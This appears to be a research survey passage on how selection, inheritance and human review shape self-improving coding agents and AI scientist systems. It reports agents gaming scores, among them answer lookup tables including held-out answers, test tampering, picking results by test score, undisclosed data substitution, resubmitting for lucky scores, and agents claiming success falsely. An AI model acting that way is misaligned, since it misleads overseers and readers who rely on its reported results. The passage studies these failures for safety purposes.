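The system chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing known quality against uncertainty. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + passes) and τ(1 + failures), where passes and failures are counted over the agent's clade. It then edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a clade with few test results, so a little-tested agent sometimes gets a high number. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which narrows the distributions and makes the choice less random.

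At each step, the system also either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests it has run. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents with 15 tests each on average, whereas giving every agent 60 tests would allow only 13.

Most agents have had few tests, so the system uses a cautious measure to choose which one to submit. It ranks them by a percentile, apparently the first, of the distribution for each agent's own results. An agent that passed 5 out of 5 tests would score 0.46, and one that passed 40 out of 60 would score about 0.52, so the second would rank higher despite its lower pass rate.

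This rule works well against luck, because a lucky agent's rating falls when its descendants do not repeat the success. Whether it works against gaming is much less clear. If the code contains a reliable exploit, the descendants inherit it just as they would a real improvement, and every test they pass with it raises their ancestor's rating. With 40 or so test results for each of the two C programs, the table of answers would win practically every draw, so the random element would offer almost no protection.

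Wang and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over to other tasks, though they did not measure gaming. In a run with 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that were not in the first set, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Much of the improvement therefore looks real, although the two sets are similar enough that a trick could work on both. The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues uses the same sampling rule, but its agents make their edits differently, and it tests them preferentially on tasks that some agent has already failed.

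### No strategy is best for every agent

SpecBench also provides the most direct comparison of selection rules. Zhao and colleagues combined three coding agents (Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with AIDE, autoresearch and a strategy called Linear. Linear always edits the latest version and submits the last one, regardless of their scores.

Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gaming gap with autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gaming gap with AIDE and did better on the held-out tests with autoresearch and Linear. The strategy hardly mattered for Claude Code, whose visible scores were nearly identical with all three and whose gap stayed between 43 and 48 points. The team concludes that search strategy affects gaming less than model capability does.

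With Claude Code, Linear does not select among the versions it produces, yet it left about the same gap as the two strategies that do. Most of the gap for this agent therefore seems to arise when the model writes the code, not when the loop decides what to keep. The Codex result suggests the opposite, since keeping the best visible score went with a larger gap than keeping no score.

Linear is an imperfect control, though, because a lot of selection may have happened within each step. The agent had up to 10 minutes per step (20 for compilers) to write code, run the visible tests and revise before a candidate reached the outer search.

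If the selection rule matters less than expected, improving the score it uses might matter more. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite while leaving the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent can build the real thing but lacks a signal to do so, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

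### Selecting for luck

A rule that keeps the best score will also keep lucky scores, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good programs. For n such candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will on average lie E_n standard deviations above the true value, where

E_n = n ∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The result is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100, so testing ten times as many candidates increases the advantage by only about one standard deviation.

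What this means in practice depends on the benchmark. Suppose that every agent has a 50% chance of solving any task. On 60 tasks, the size of the subset that both Gödel machines used, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 6.5 percentage points. Larger benchmarks have smaller errors:

| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard error | Expected best score of 10 agents | Expected best score of 100 agents |
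|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 60% | 66% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 55% | 59% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 53% | 56% |

With 100 equally good agents and 60 tasks, selection would still appear to produce a gain of 16 points. Real agents from one lineage tend to solve the same tasks, so their errors are not independent and the false gain is probably smaller.

Luck of this size cannot explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, but it could easily explain smaller differences. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of three methods, the final agents solved 34, 32 and 30 tasks on the 60-task subset (56.7%, 53.3% and 50.0%), so each method is ahead of the next by two tasks.

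Testing the leaders again is a remedy that takes little extra compute, and the DGM partly does this. It tests a new agent on 10 tasks, then on another 50 if the agent can still edit code. On SWE-bench, it adds another 140 tasks only for agents that score above 40% and are among the top two. But the final score still includes the first 60 tasks, so an agent that gained 16 points by luck on those would keep an advantage of about 5 points over all 200. Scoring agents only on the 140 new tasks would remove this advantage.

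Candidates are rarely all equally good, of course. If their true quality also varies, with standard deviation σ_q, and the error has standard deviation σ_e, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

With 5 points of real variation and 6.5 points of error, this share is 37%. The best of 100 agents would appear to be about 21 points above average but really be about 8 above. Selecting on a noisy score therefore finds better agents but greatly exaggerates how much better they are.

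In a single chain, luck can also obstruct progress. If the loop never rescores the incumbent, a lucky score becomes the bar for every later version. A new version that is really 5 points better will usually lose to an incumbent whose score was 10 points too high.

These calculations assume that nobody uses the scores to write the next candidate, but a research agent does. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this harder case, in which an agent trains a model, gets its score on a fixed validation set, uses the score to decide what to try next, and repeats this T times. The gap between the reported loss and the true loss can then in principle become large, because the agent may fit the particular examples in the validation set.

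### What the final choice costs

Machine-learning competitions can be used to measure how well an agent selects among its candidates, because they have a test set that the agent never sees. An agent normally submits the solution with the best validation score. Researchers can compare this with the "oracle" choice, the solution from the same run with the best test score.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared agents' final choices on MLE-bench with those of an oracle that picks the candidate with the best test score. The oracle's choices won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often. In those extra cases, the agent had already produced a medal-winning solution but did not select it. The figure somewhat overstates the avoidable loss, since the oracle also benefits from luck on the test set.

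Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined the causes with AIRA2, the successor to that system, on 30 of the competitions. They measured its percentile rank among the human competitors. In one version, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. The other version used a fixed split, with 80% of the data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. In that version, the agents could not see the labels of the last two parts, and separate code scored their solutions.

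| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split, hidden labels | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These averages differ by 15.0 and 19.7 points, while the paper's text puts the gains at 13.0 and 18.4. On either count the effect is large. With self-reported scores, two more days of search brought no improvement at all. With the fixed split, the agent kept improving, and its final choice was only about 4 points below the oracle's. (These are percentile points, so they are not comparable with the medal rates of the earlier study.)

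The team then tested whether the search had overfitted to the 10% of the data that guided it. If it had, choosing the final solution on the untouched 10% should have given clearly better results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising under both methods. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data, though they expect true overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

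"Noise" here includes both luck and bugs. Some solutions won because of a lucky split of the data, an advantage that disappears when the split is fixed. Others had bugs in their evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score whatever the data, and the team reports that such a bug ruined all later progress in the run. Descendants can inherit this kind of bug because it is in the code, and it affects selection in the same way as a deliberate exploit. The experiment does not show how much of the 15 to 20 points came from luck, bugs or agents gaming the scores they reported.

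Hidden labels also fail if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code for those 11 solutions and found no integrity problems in six but some concern in the other five. The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent had downloaded the original dataset from a public repository and built a table of the correct answers, including those for the test questions. It used its trained model only for questions that the table did not cover. The solution scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. The agent in the C compiler case also looked up answers in a table, but the FinQA table included the held-out answers, so there was no gaming gap to reveal the problem.

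## Heredity: what later versions inherit

Once a loop has chosen a parent, the next version can inherit the parent's code, and it may also receive a record of earlier attempts, lessons from other tasks, or a language model trained on what earlier agents wrote. Any one of these channels can be enough to pass on a habit of gaming.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) orders the lasting changes to an agent by depth, from memory and tools through the scaffold to the model's weights. The paper argues that deeper changes can affect more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. The table below adds the solution being edited and the scaffolds that pass between teams. Its last column is mostly inference from how the systems work.

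| Channel | How accurately it copies | What ends the line |
|---|---|---|
| The solution being edited | Exactly, apart from the edit | The search abandons its branch, or the run ends |
| The record of attempts in the prompt | Word for word or as a summary, depending on the scaffold | The summary omits it, or the run ends |
| Memory kept between tasks | As a lesson in a model's own words | Someone deletes it, or the agent never retrieves it |
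| The scaffold's code | Exactly, apart from the edit | An edit removes it, or another lineage wins |
| A scaffold adopted by another team | Exactly at first, then with human changes | The team switches to different code |
| Model weights | As a tendency, not as text | Developers train a model without the data |

### The solution and the record of attempts

When AIDE₈₅ improves a program, the new version keeps everything the edit doesn't change, including a table of stored answers or a fixed random seed. A gamed solution therefore persists until the search stops editing its branch, or until the run ends and the agent submits something else.

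AIDE₈₅ also passes on a strategy label. It writes each draft under one of five strategies, such as *conservative* or *ensemble*, and every descendant keeps its parent's label. In most steps, the agent picks a strategy by a standard rule that favours those with good results or few trials, then edits the best program with that label. Every five steps, it instead takes the best program overall and continues it under a different strategy. Srikanth and colleagues explain that this keeps the progress of a stalled line while trying a new approach. The switch would also carry an exploit in the best program into a second strategy.

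A candidate that inherits no code can still inherit ideas from the record of earlier attempts. AIDE₀ puts the full history of earlier programs and their output into each drafting prompt, so a new draft can reuse a technique from a program it does not descend from. AIDE₈₅ instead uses a short summary of the starting program and recent candidates. Its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. The main benefit is lower cost, but older ideas are less likely to survive unless they are in a program that the search still edits.

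A record that grows too long may stop a lineage. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always edits its best version so far, with the entire history available. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, SICA's queries repeatedly exceeded the model's input limit after 360 of 800 planned test runs, and it could make no further changes. The growing history is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

### Memory that outlasts a task

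Some agents keep notes for later tasks. SWE-Exp, for example, condenses successful and failed software repairs into lessons for future ones. Such lessons are passed on less accurately than code because a model has to decide what the lesson is. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a correct repair can produce an overgeneralised memory, and that an accurate lesson has no effect if the agent never retrieves it.

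Two studies describe agents that retained mistakes. In Asadolahi et al. (2026), agents rated failed episodes too highly in memory and later retrieved them. Correcting the ratings raised accuracy on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, from 54.0% to 56.9%. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) reports that in 15 of 60 runs, a false belief that something had failed in one episode led to a lasting scaffold rule.

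These results concern errors, but a trick for gaming a test could enter memory in the same way. Zhou and colleagues classified the feedback that 108 methods use to update coding agents. Of these methods, 99 used test results or other outcomes of execution, and only five used human judgements. If an agent games a test, a method that relies on the test result will record a success and may store the trick as a lesson.

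### The scaffold's code and the AIDE lineage

Scaffold code outlasts any single task and is copied exactly enough to be traced. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) can reconstruct every agent in their system from the original source and its chain of edits.

AIDE is a good example of such a lineage because part of it predates the automated loop. Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed AIDE for machine-learning engineering. Srikanth and colleagues needed an ancestor for more varied tasks, so they created AIDE₀ by removing the parts specific to machine learning and keeping the tree search. After seven accepted rewrites, AIDE₈₅ chooses parents differently, but it still grows a tree of programs and has operations for drafting and improving them. The loop inherited these features from human designers.

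Weco's production agent, which did the rewriting, largely shares the design and architecture of AIDE₀. Any blind spot the two agents share would be difficult for the loop to remove.

Other projects have used AIDE without producing descendants of it. A scaffold has descendants in the evolutionary sense only when somebody changes it and builds further versions on the result. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran AIDE in their study of diversity, and Zhao and colleagues used it as a search strategy in SpecBench, but in both projects it was a tool or an object of study. SpecBench is also not an independent case, because its first two authors lead the AIDE² paper.

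### Parts with no known benefit

The loop in AIDE² accepts or rejects a rewrite as a whole, so if one change raises the grade, every other change also becomes part of the next incumbent. Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene with no benefit spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

One such part may be the penalty on outlying scores in AIDE₈₅, which never changed a choice. A simple version of such a rule shows why. Suppose that the penalty is a fraction λ of the distance between a score s and the median m of the top candidates. For a score above the median, the adjusted score is

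s′ = s − λ(s − m) = (1 − λ)s + λm

As long as λ is less than 1, a higher s still gives a higher s′, so the rule doesn't change the order of the candidates. With a median of 80 and λ = 0.5, a lucky 95 becomes 87.5 and a solid 90 becomes 85. The lucky candidate's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, but it still wins.

Useless parts can accumulate in the code because the loop replaces the incumbent only with a rewrite that gets a better grade. Deleting a useless rule should leave the grade about the same, so the loop would keep the deletion only if the grade rose by chance or the same rewrite included a useful change.

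Srikanth and colleagues write that it is unclear which components drive AIDE₈₅'s performance and which, if any, are unused remains of earlier steps. Some later additions may hurt performance on certain tasks. AIDE₈₅ did better than the earlier AIDE₄₇ on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, but worse on MLE-Bench and a weather-forecasting task. Removing one component at a time and grading the agent again would help identify which components matter, but small effects would be hard to separate from noise.

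Later versions of self-rewriting agents also inherit leftover files. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, many agents saved their latest edits as a patch file, usually under the same name. The next agent's patch then recorded changes to the previous patch, and as this repeated, some lines came to begin with several nested plus and minus signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this record might encourage more far-sighted edits, but did not test whether it helps.

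Another agent in the same experiments wrote a function that was supposed to diagnose and fix errors. If a Python module is missing, the function only notes that it "would attempt to install" it, then returns "true", which the function's description says means the errors have been fixed. This looks like unfinished work rather than an exploit. But if other parts of the agent rely on the returned value, they will treat an unsolved problem as solved, and the same will happen in every descendant that keeps the function.

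A harmful habit could spread in the same way if it does not lower the grade. For instance, if an agent takes shortcuts only on kernel tasks, a loop that never tests kernels cannot select against those shortcuts. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a faulty or adversarial self-edit can persist in descendants.

### How well a score predicts the descendants

A good agent can have poor descendants even when its code is copied exactly, because the next edit may break something or the parent may have scored well by luck. Wang and colleagues measured how closely an agent's performance is related to that of its descendants, which is the nearest thing in these systems to the parent-offspring correlation that Lewontin's third principle requires.

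The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) paper compares the ratings that SICA, the DGM and the HGM use to choose parents with the highest score that any of an agent's descendants reached in a finished search tree. SICA and the DGM essentially rate an agent by its own benchmark score, while the HGM uses the pooled results of its clade (the agent and all its descendants). To avoid predicting a result from itself, the paper excludes from the HGM's rating the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant.

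The tests came from 60-task subsets of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, with a budget of 800 test runs per system. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more tests.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
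|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade results (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score (the square of the correlation between the two scores). Selection can improve later generations only to the extent that they inherit their parents' advantage, which the breeder's equation quantifies. If a loop picks a parent two standard deviations above average and the correlation is 0.285, we would expect the parent's best descendant to be only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average for best descendants.

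These correlations probably rest on few agents. SICA tests each version on the full set of tasks, so 360 test runs on SWE-bench would cover only six agents, and 800 on Polyglot about 13. The DGM tests weak agents on fewer tasks, so the budget allows between 13 and 80 agents. With six agents, a correlation of 0.444 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.9. The evidence that an agent's own score is a poor predictor is at most suggestive. The HGM's advantage on SWE-bench is also much smaller without the weighting (0.512 versus 0.406). Noise in the scores lowers the measured correlation, so the agents' true quality may be more heritable than it appears in the table.

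Some traits can be strongly heritable even when the whole score correlates only weakly between parent and child versions. The score depends on many parts of the scaffold, and an edit can easily disrupt some of them. An exploit contained in a few lines may survive these edits and give each descendant the same advantage. Gaming would then respond to selection more reliably than general skill does. This inference is plausible, but testing it requires tracking a particular exploit through a lineage.

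### Scaffolds that pass between teams

Code from the DGM passed to another team when Wang and colleagues took their initial agent from its official code, with minor changes such as a time limit. The agent queries a language model in a single loop and has tools for editing files and running shell commands. Wang and colleagues removed the file editor for their longest run, so humans also shaped this lineage.

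Test tasks also passed between teams. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reused the 60 SWE-bench tasks from the first two stages of testing in the DGM. A scaffold that happens to suit these tasks would therefore have an advantage in all three projects. Using different tasks in each project would make such a fit easier to notice.

Even an exact copy may work differently in a new setting. Liu and colleagues evolved scaffolds on Polyglot and then ran them on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The scaffold evolved with the HGM had gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but on the new tasks it scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for its ancestor. The scaffold from the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 26.7%. Changing the language model was less of a problem for Yan and colleagues, whose evolved scaffold beat the initial one with all seven other models they tried, by an average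 of 25.7 percentage points. But these tests used the same 60 Polyglot tasks on which the scaffold had evolved, so they don't show that it transfers to new tasks.

### Weights trained on earlier agents' work

An agent's habits can also enter the weights of a new model if developers train that model on the agent's output. This often happens through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. When another model wrote the examples, the process is called distillation. The new model learns a tendency to act in a certain way, so it can inherit a habit even if none of the old code survives.

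A score often determines which examples a model is trained on. Agent-RLVR, a method covered in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on its successful attempts at programming tasks and uses unit tests to identify the failures. An attempt that passed the tests by gaming them would count as a success and could become training data.

A small share of such examples may be enough. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a minimal environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the code that tests its answer. They check the mathematics separately, so they know when a model has passed the test without solving the problem. Open-weight models learned to cheat when just 1% of their fine-tuning data consisted of cheating examples. The cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results,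 and this training amplified it and spread it beyond the original domain.

In evolutionary terms, the fine-tuning transmits the trait and the reinforcement learning selects for it. A developer who tests the model only after fine-tuning might therefore underestimate the problem.

A filter for the examples would have to be very accurate. If 10% of the transcripts contain cheating and the filter catches nine out of ten cases, about 1.1% of the remaining transcripts contain it. AIDE₈₅ gamed 32% of the kernel cases in its test. At that rate, a filter would have to catch about 98% of the gaming to leave it in less than 1% of the remaining transcripts.

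That comparison is only a rough guide. Khalifa and colleagues studied tampering with a test in a deliberately simple environment, whereas a kernel that is fast only in isolation may be an unintended shortcut. Models might learn such shortcuts less readily, or developers might find them harder to filter out. Either way, discarding the agent that cheated does not help once its transcripts are in the training data. Developers would have to return to a model from before that training or retrain on cleaner data.

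### Exchange between lineages

Smaldino and McElreath argue that poor methods also spread when researchers imitate successful colleagues. Several agent-development systems now have an equivalent of this imitation, which lets a trick move between lineages.

The Mendel Gödel Machine uses cross-lineage hybridization, which compares two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one agent solved it, the system edits the one that failed, and the new version continues that agent's lineage. Liu and colleagues tested hybridization on 60 Polyglot tasks. The full system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while a version without hybridization raised it to only 74.6%. The researchers acknowledge that they could afford only a few independent runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

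Other systems share more than behaviour. According to Yan and colleagues, Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) gives a small group of parents access to each other's patches, and HarnessBank recombines scaffolds from a common pool.

Yan and colleagues go further with Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), which they presented in October 2026. It uses the records of the whole population to improve one parent:

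1. The system selects a parent and a task.
2. A language model compares how earlier agents handled that task, including their code and past edits.
3. It summarises how many agents succeeded, what might explain the difference, and which files to inspect.
4. A further step checks this explanation against the parent's own code and logs, and proposes one change.

The system had records from 17 agents that had tried the same software problem. Six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch, and one had changed only the tests. Comparing these records led to a new check that a patch exists before the agent finishes, with a limited number of attempts to repair an empty one.

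Agents that do not qualify as parents still contribute their records, so an agent can influence later versions without having any descendants.

To measure how far this works, Yan and colleagues calculated a consolidation rate, which reflects the share of tasks solvable by earlier agents that the new agents can also solve. On Polyglot, the rate averaged 72.9% for PCE and 44.6% for GEA over three runs each. On SWE-bench, the rates did not clearly differ, averaging 35.6% for PCE and 33.1% for GEA over two runs each.

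The Polyglot experiments also suggest that the comparison matters more than the amount of information. Versions of the system that received findings about the population as a whole had a best score of at least 95.0% by the second generation. The version that received only a separate summary of each agent and the version that saw only the parents were still between 80% and 85%.

The same process could spread gaming efficiently. If one agent passes a task with a trick, a comparison of successes and failures is likely to pick out the trick as the difference. The next edit could then add it to an unrelated agent. Barring the original agent from becoming a parent would not prevent this, since its records remain in use. The comparison might also expose the trick, but only if the model reading the records recognises it as gaming and the system acts on that.

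Yan and colleagues measured performance but did not measure gaming. PCE kept its advantage over GEA on three sets of tasks that were not used during evolution, so much of what spread was probably real skill.

Exchange also makes it harder to tell where an exploit came from. If two lineages in the DGM contain the same exploit, either a common ancestor had it or each lineage found it separately. In PCE, it could also have crossed from one lineage to the other, in which case the two occurrences would not be independent evidence that agents tend to discover it.

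## Selection by people: which agents and results are carried forward

Automatic loops choose among candidates, but people decide which agents and results are used outside the loop. Developers choose which agent to release, reviewers which papers to accept, and other teams which scaffold to build on. Wang and colleagues, for example, took their initial agent from the DGM's code. This level of selection is the closest to Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 argument that a laboratory prospers because its results look successful to people who rarely see how it got them.

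The argument applies to research agents only if people reward results that look good and fail to notice when the methods behind them are bad. Nobody seems to have followed such choices through several generations of agents. The available studies address the narrower question of how often someone who examines an agent's work can tell that something is wrong with it.

### Four pitfalls in AI scientist systems

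In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task from idea to finished paper. They looked for four faults that a reader could easily overlook: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and choosing results after seeing the test scores.

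The team invented a new task so that the language models could not have memorised the answers. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and must decide whether it satisfies a hidden rule, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles and that the fourth shape is red. The team ran a separate experiment for each fault.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the team offered them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, listed the best known score for each, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 80% when the team withheld the scores. The scores did affect The AI Scientist v2, which made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels with the scores listed and 18% without them.

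To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. Even a program that knows the rule should then score only about 80% or 70% on the test set, so a higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. The team found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. However, The AI Scientist v2 scored above these limits in five runs, and reached 100% in three of them, after replacing the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Neither of the Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the substitution, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also omitted it. Someone who read only such a paper would see an excellent score on what appeared to be the assigned benchmark.

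The third experiment offered two equally valid metrics, with label errors that lowered one of them. The order in which the instructions listed the metrics affected which were reported more than their scores did. When the instructions listed one particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it had the worse score. With the order reversed, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the one with the better score in three runs, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as the training loss.

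The clearest result concerned choosing by test score. Both systems have an internal step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. The team gave this step five candidates from the same project, ranked from best to worst by their training and validation scores. The test scores followed the same order in one condition and the reverse order in the other. A sound procedure ignores test scores, so the reversal should have made no difference. The table gives the results of 200 trials per condition.

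| System | Best candidate chosen, test scores in the same order | Best candidate chosen, test scores reversed | Worst candidate chosen, same order | Worst candidate chosen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In The AI Scientist v2, the worst candidate was selected almost half the time when it had the best test score. This selection happens before any person sees the result, so reviewers trying to judge a paper on its merits are already looking at the luckiest of several experiments.

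### Detection with and without the logs

The team then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the faults. For each pitfall, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault. In one condition it received only the paper, and in the other it also received the system's logs and code. The table shows how often its verdict was correct, where guessing would give 50%.

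| Pitfall | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was practically useless for this purpose, as we would expect if the faults lie in decisions it doesn't mention. This supports the team's recommendation that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

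These figures may not hold for human reviewers, who might do better or worse than the model. The team also inserted some faults into existing projects by hand, and changed the logs to match, because the systems rarely or never produced them. These faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor was far from reliable. It caught 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers need closer review, but a person would still have to review them.

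### A knowledgeable researcher and a misleading run

People can have the logs and still miss what is in them. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described several automated research runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on one research task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. Every submission received a score on hidden data and a place on a leaderboard. The agents could not see the data, but they could see the scores, so the scores could guide selection.

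In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without making it less coherent. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the steadily rising score gave the same impression. But the logs showed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public evaluation as uninformative and worked directly against the hidden one. A third had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

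The team found these episodes with what it calls check-ins. It copied an agent's conversation mid-run, asked the copy what it was working on, and had another model judge how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intention. An agent can lie in a check-in, so the team warns against relying on the method too heavily. The team also regards the episodes as small and thinks the run was good overall. The researcher's mistake still matters for selection, because a researcher who used that mistaken impression to choose agents or prompts for the next project would have had no reason to avoid the ones that gamed the score.

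The opposite mistake also occurred. In another task, agents had to write a blog post supporting a given position, and a language model scored their drafts. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to exploit noise in the scores. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run entirely, but the check-ins found periods of real work in it. For example, one agent that had restarted with an empty memory collected and analysed posts from an online forum, though it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

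In Arcadia's most successful run, the metric failed because the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests of their own and improved their methods against those. The team suggests that the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because there was no score left to raise. A repeat run went much the same way, but it used the same task, so this may not be typical.

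The team also suspects that researchers who already have an opinion of a run will ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. If so, logs are useful mainly to researchers who are open to finding something they didn't expect.

### One accepted paper out of four attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows how much human selection can lie behind a single AI-written paper. It follows four research ideas through a system in which six agents, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned and evaluated the research, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper passed review by three AI reviewers and one human reviewer, as well as an audit of its code.

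People did much of the selecting before the paper reached a reviewer. The system started from more than 135 published papers, and Trehan and Chopra asked the source papers' authors about the most promising ideas. After the early failures, Trehan and Chopra chose the fourth idea because the system could probably complete it, which mattered more to them than novelty. They also ended most of the failed experiments themselves instead of leaving the decision to the agent responsible for revisions.

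The failures would have been easy to miss in a summary. One project was supposed to combine a learned model of the world with a tree search, but the coding agent ran into time limits and replaced the tree search with a simpler method. In another, the agent trained a system on dummy rewards of zero, and the baseline performed 95% below established results. The automated evaluation caught both problems, but the agents tended to announce success, which Trehan and Chopra attribute partly to evaluators that read the agents' own reports instead of the raw logs. Even in the successful project, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person intervened. People also did two rounds of editing with Claude Code, and the second toned down exaggerated claims.

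The accepted paper tested a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and found that the method performed poorly. The acceptance of this negative result is a small counterexample to the 2016 argument, which depends on a preference for positive findings. Reviewers who accept a well-documented failure give agents and their developers less reason to produce a false success. But one acceptance at an experimental conference is weak evidence of what other venues would do.

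### Acceptance by chance

An acceptance is weak evidence of quality even at established conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

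Developers can exploit this variation without gaming any individual paper. Generating papers is cheap, so they can submit many and mention only the ones that were accepted. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten such papers have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. This is the same selection for luck as in an automatic loop, except that the noise comes from reviewers instead of a test set. Readers can see this selection when developers also report the failures, as Trehan and Chopra did. The AI Scientist v2 also discloses that its developers submitted three manuscripts to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

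Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter form of review. They took one research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of language model credit and additional computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that data have changed since a model was trained. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

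The reviewers objected that the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions went beyond the evidence. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. However, it could do all of the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments.

Neither paper appears to have involved gaming. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. On five occasions a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about the agent's conduct had expected it to cherry-pick its results or search for a significant one.

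The experiment therefore shows that experts can recognise weak research that an agent presents honestly, but not whether they would recognise gamed research, because they had none to review. The weaknesses were also visible in the papers, and AI reviewers identified many of them, so they are easier to catch than selection by test score that a paper does not disclose.

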